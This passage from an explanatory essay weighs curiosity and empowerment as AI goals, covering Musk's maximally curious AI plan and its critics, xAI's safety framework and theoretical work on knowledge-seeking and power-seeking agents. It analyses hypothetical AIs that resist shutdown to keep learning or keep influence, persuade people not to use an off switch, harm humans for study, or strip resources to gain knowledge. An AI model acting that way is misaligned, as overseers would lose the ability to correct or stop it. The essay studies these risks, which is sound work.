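Another commenter thinks that curiosity emerges only under certain conditions. The surroundings have to be unpredictable but learnable, and the learner needs a memory and a life long enough to make learning worth the effort. AI systems may avoid some of these requirements. Copies of one model can pool their experience and learn from huge records of what people have done. Each copy could even keep acting on a single hypothesis until it succeeded or failed, so that the population explored even though no copy was curious. So far, though, developers have not abandoned exploration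 bonuses, and several recent methods for training language models add one.

Soares and Yudkowsky concede that language models may end up with instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values, as people did, and that an AI rewarded early for exploring might develop its own instincts about information. But they expect those instincts to differ from human curiosity.

Their fifth step conflicts with another of their arguments. They describe an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes, and argue that it would refuse to become an AI that wanted happiness, because the change would lead to fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake should refuse to replace that value with a calculation of what discoveries are good for. It would agree only if it regarded its curiosity as a habit. Soares and Yudkowsky could repair the argument this way,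 since they distinguish having a drive from endorsing it. But then an AI would drop its curiosity only if its training had produced the drive without the endorsement.

### Musk's maximally curious AI

Elon Musk hopes that an AI would value discovery, and that this would protect people. When he launched his company xAI in 2023, he proposed making its AI "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking", in words that Scott Alexander quotes in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He gave the argument again in February 2026, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison:

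1. An AI that wants to understand the universe will be curious about everything in it.
2. Humanity is more interesting than what would be left without it, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars.
3. Destroying humanity would yield only a tiny increase in the number of robots or solar cells, and would lose all the information about how people might develop.
4. Such an AI would therefore keep humanity and want to see it grow.

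Musk told Patel that these were "only probabilities". He also said that people would not stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are, and that this goal was the best he could think of. He mentioned chimpanzees as a precedent, saying that people could exterminate them but instead protect them in reserves.

The second step compares humanity with rocks, but the AI would be choosing between humanity and everything else it could do with the same matter and energy. Patel pointed out that people may be less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that many copies of one robot would add little. This is a fair point, but as Patel said, the AI could make a million different kinds of robot.

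The result also depends on what "interesting" means. If it means surprising, television static is more interesting than any city, and if it means informative, people become less interesting as the AI learns about them. Alexander mentions both problems, pointing out that random noise is more complex than people by some technical definitions, and that scientists who have built colonies of contented rats to see what happens have then gone back to less pleasant experiments. Humanity keeps changing, so there would always be something new to learn, but an AI could also get new information by interfering with people.

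Alexander's main objection is that an AI could find humans interesting and still harm them. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer as a control group, or scan everyone and study simulations instead. Soares and Yudkowsky similarly argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

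Both also doubt that anyone could build the AI that Musk describes. Alexander imagines a developer who rewards an AI whenever it seems curious. The AI explores jungles and sends probes to distant moons, as intended, but its actual goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system. Alexander suggests first building an AI that follows orders. People could then tell it to be curious and tell it to stop if that went badly, whereas an AI that was curious above all else would have no reason to obey.

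Soares and Yudkowsky cite an incident with xAI's chatbot Grok as evidence of the same difficulty. xAI had instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it ended up calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic accusations. The incident shows how far a chatbot can depart from what its developer intended, but it is weaker evidence about curiosity because the instruction concerned what Grok should be willing to say, not whether it should seek information.

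Musk told Patel that an AI has to exist to understand the universe. If so, a maximally curious AI has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

### What xAI says now

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (SpaceX, 2026). When Musk announced the merger, he again said that understanding the universe was part of the mission (Fortune, 2026). In its safety framework of 30 June 2026, xAI describes its mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI", with rigorous safety and security throughout development (xAI, 2026).

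This wording differs from the 2023 proposal in two ways. "Truth-seeking" may require less than "curious", because an AI can be truthful about what it knows without wanting to know more. But *Making Life Multiplanetary*, an unofficial summary of SpaceX's filing, quotes a definition of truth seeking as the "relentless pursuit" of what is objectively true, which sounds much more like curiosity. The larger change is the word "helpful", which makes the AI's work for people part of the mission.

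xAI does not rely on curiosity alone. An earlier version of the framework, from xAI (2025), sorts the behaviours it evaluates into three groups: how easily people can abuse a model, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and capabilities with harmful uses, such as hacking. Musk also told Patel that xAI was developing tools to trace a model's mistakes and attempts at deception to their origin. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls Musk's ideas about alignment confused. He also writes that xAI's former safety team has left and that Musk responded by saying safety was everyone's job.

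Musk has not become more optimistic about controlling AI. Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială* reports that in an August 2026 speech he told the staff of Cursor, a programming company that SpaceX had bought, that people would not be able to control AI. He said his company therefore needed to build technology to control it automatically before its rivals did.

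### Five ways to use curiosity or control

A designer has several alternatives to making curiosity an AI's highest goal. The table compares five designs by what the agent would do if its goal conflicted with people's interests, and by whether that goal could ever be fully satisfied.

| Design | In a conflict with people's interests | Ever satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary bonus, removed after training | Pursues its task, unless a drive has survived | Nothing left to satisfy, unless a drive has survived |
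| Permanent bonus alongside a task | Trades them against the bonus at a rate that β sets | Depends on the formula and the supply of new things |
| Knowledge as the only goal | Ignores them, except where they affect what it can learn | Only if the world ran out of things to learn |
| The agent's own empowerment | Resists anyone who could limit it or switch it off | Possibly, but it would have to guard what it had |
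| Empowerment of the people it serves | Keeps their options open, sometimes against their wishes | Possibly, but it would have to keep protecting their options |

A temporary bonus is the most cautious choice, and Never Give Up comes close to it by training one policy without the bonus (β = 0). But removing the bonus does not remove what the agent learned while receiving it. A designer could check for a leftover drive by adapting Wang and Hayden's criteria for monkeys. The trained agent would choose between a little extra task reward and information it had good reason to consider useless. If it regularly gave up reward for the information, and gave up more when there was more information, it would still have something like curiosity.

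With a permanent bonus, β sets how much extrinsic reward the agent will give up for each unit of bonus. If harming someone reduces the agent's extrinsic reward by 5 units and β is 0.1, the agent will accept the harm for any discovery worth more than 50 units of bonus. If the extrinsic reward leaves the harm out, the agent will ignore it at any value of β. A separate limit on harm, as in the constrained methods for safe exploration, would be safer.

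### Knowledge as the only goal

Laurent Orseau worked out what an agent would do if its only goal were to gain knowledge. His first version, from 2011, was designed for worlds without randomness, and would have sought out noise in a random world. In 2013, Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter described a version that maximises expected information gain over all the environments a computer could simulate. They proved that it doesn't treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the results of even the actions it doesn't take.

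A knowledge-seeking agent has one advantage over an agent that maximises reward. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. A reward-maximising agent would use the device to show itself high rewards forever, but a knowledge-seeking agent would have no reason to keep using it, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

The agent doesn't take people's interests into account. It would compare asking a person a question with dissecting them purely by how much it expected to learn from each. Orseau and colleagues also proved that it avoids traps it could never get out of, since a trapped agent learns little. This helps protect the agent from danger, but being switched off is also such a trap, so the agent would have a reason to avoid it.

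An agent that wants only knowledge might never be satisfied either. Each time the number of pulls on lever B doubles, the learner gains about half a bit of information about the odds, so it learns as much from the second million pulls as from the second thousand. An agent with other goals would stop when half a bit was no longer worth the effort, but one that wants only knowledge would stop pulling only if it could learn faster somewhere else.

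### Power for the agent

An agent that maximised its own empowerment would be dangerous in a more direct way. Switching it off would reduce its influence to zero, so we should expect it to try to prevent this in any situation. Empowerment has a ceiling, because an agent can't have more bits of influence than its sensors can register. An agent could reach that ceiling and have nothing more to gain, but it would still have to stop anyone from taking its influence away. Better sensors would also raise the ceiling.

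An agent may seek power even if its designer never mentions power. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments, the best policies for most goals keep the agent's options open. Suppose one door leads to being switched off, and another leads to a room from which the agent can reach any of five other outcomes. If the agent's goal is a random ranking of the six outcomes, its favourite is behind the second door five times out of six. With 99 outcomes behind that door, the figure is 99%.

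The theorem concerns optimal policies and counts over possible goals, but training doesn't produce perfect policies or draw goals at random, so the theorem can't be used to estimate how likely a trained AI is to seek power. It does mean that a designer can't rule out power-seeking just by leaving empowerment out of the reward. An agent that wanted empowerment for its own sake would choose the second door every time.

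### Power for the people it serves

The same measure looks much more promising if the agent maximises someone else's empowerment. If a person is stuck in a corner of the grid, a robot could raise her empowerment by clearing the walls so that she has more squares to choose from. The robot wouldn't need to know where she wanted to go, which is useful because people's goals are hard to infer.

In 2025, Evan Ellis and colleagues applied this idea to a language model that helps people write code. Their assistant fills in text that is easy to predict and stops when the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a baseline assistant 78% of the time. This is encouraging, though a small study of code completion can't show how a much more powerful agent would behave.

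People do not always want more options. An agent seeking its own empowerment would stay out of the vault, and a robot that maximised a person's empowerment would likewise keep her out, even if she wanted to be inside. It might also discourage her from making a binding promise or giving away her savings.

A robot designed to increase a person's empowerment would have a reason to let her keep an off switch and another to persuade her not to press it. If she can bring about eight outcomes, the switch adds a ninth and raises her empowerment by 0.17 bits. But once she has turned the robot off, it can't help her any more, and she may have fewer options from then on.

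Helping one person can also disempower another. Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested this in 2025 in simulated grids with more than one person. Agents that maximised one person's empowerment sometimes greatly reduced another's influence and rewards. Maximising both people's empowerment together reduced this harm, but the person the agent was meant to assist then received lower rewards.

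In the same year, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed an objective that covers many people and gives extra weight to those with the least power. It also accounts for people not always acting in their own best interests. The 2026 work on goal revelation addresses another gap by measuring the power of people who can change their plans as they go. Both still require deciding whose power counts and how to compare one person's options with another's. Musk hoped to avoid such choices when he proposed curiosity as an alternative to programming someone's morality into an AI.
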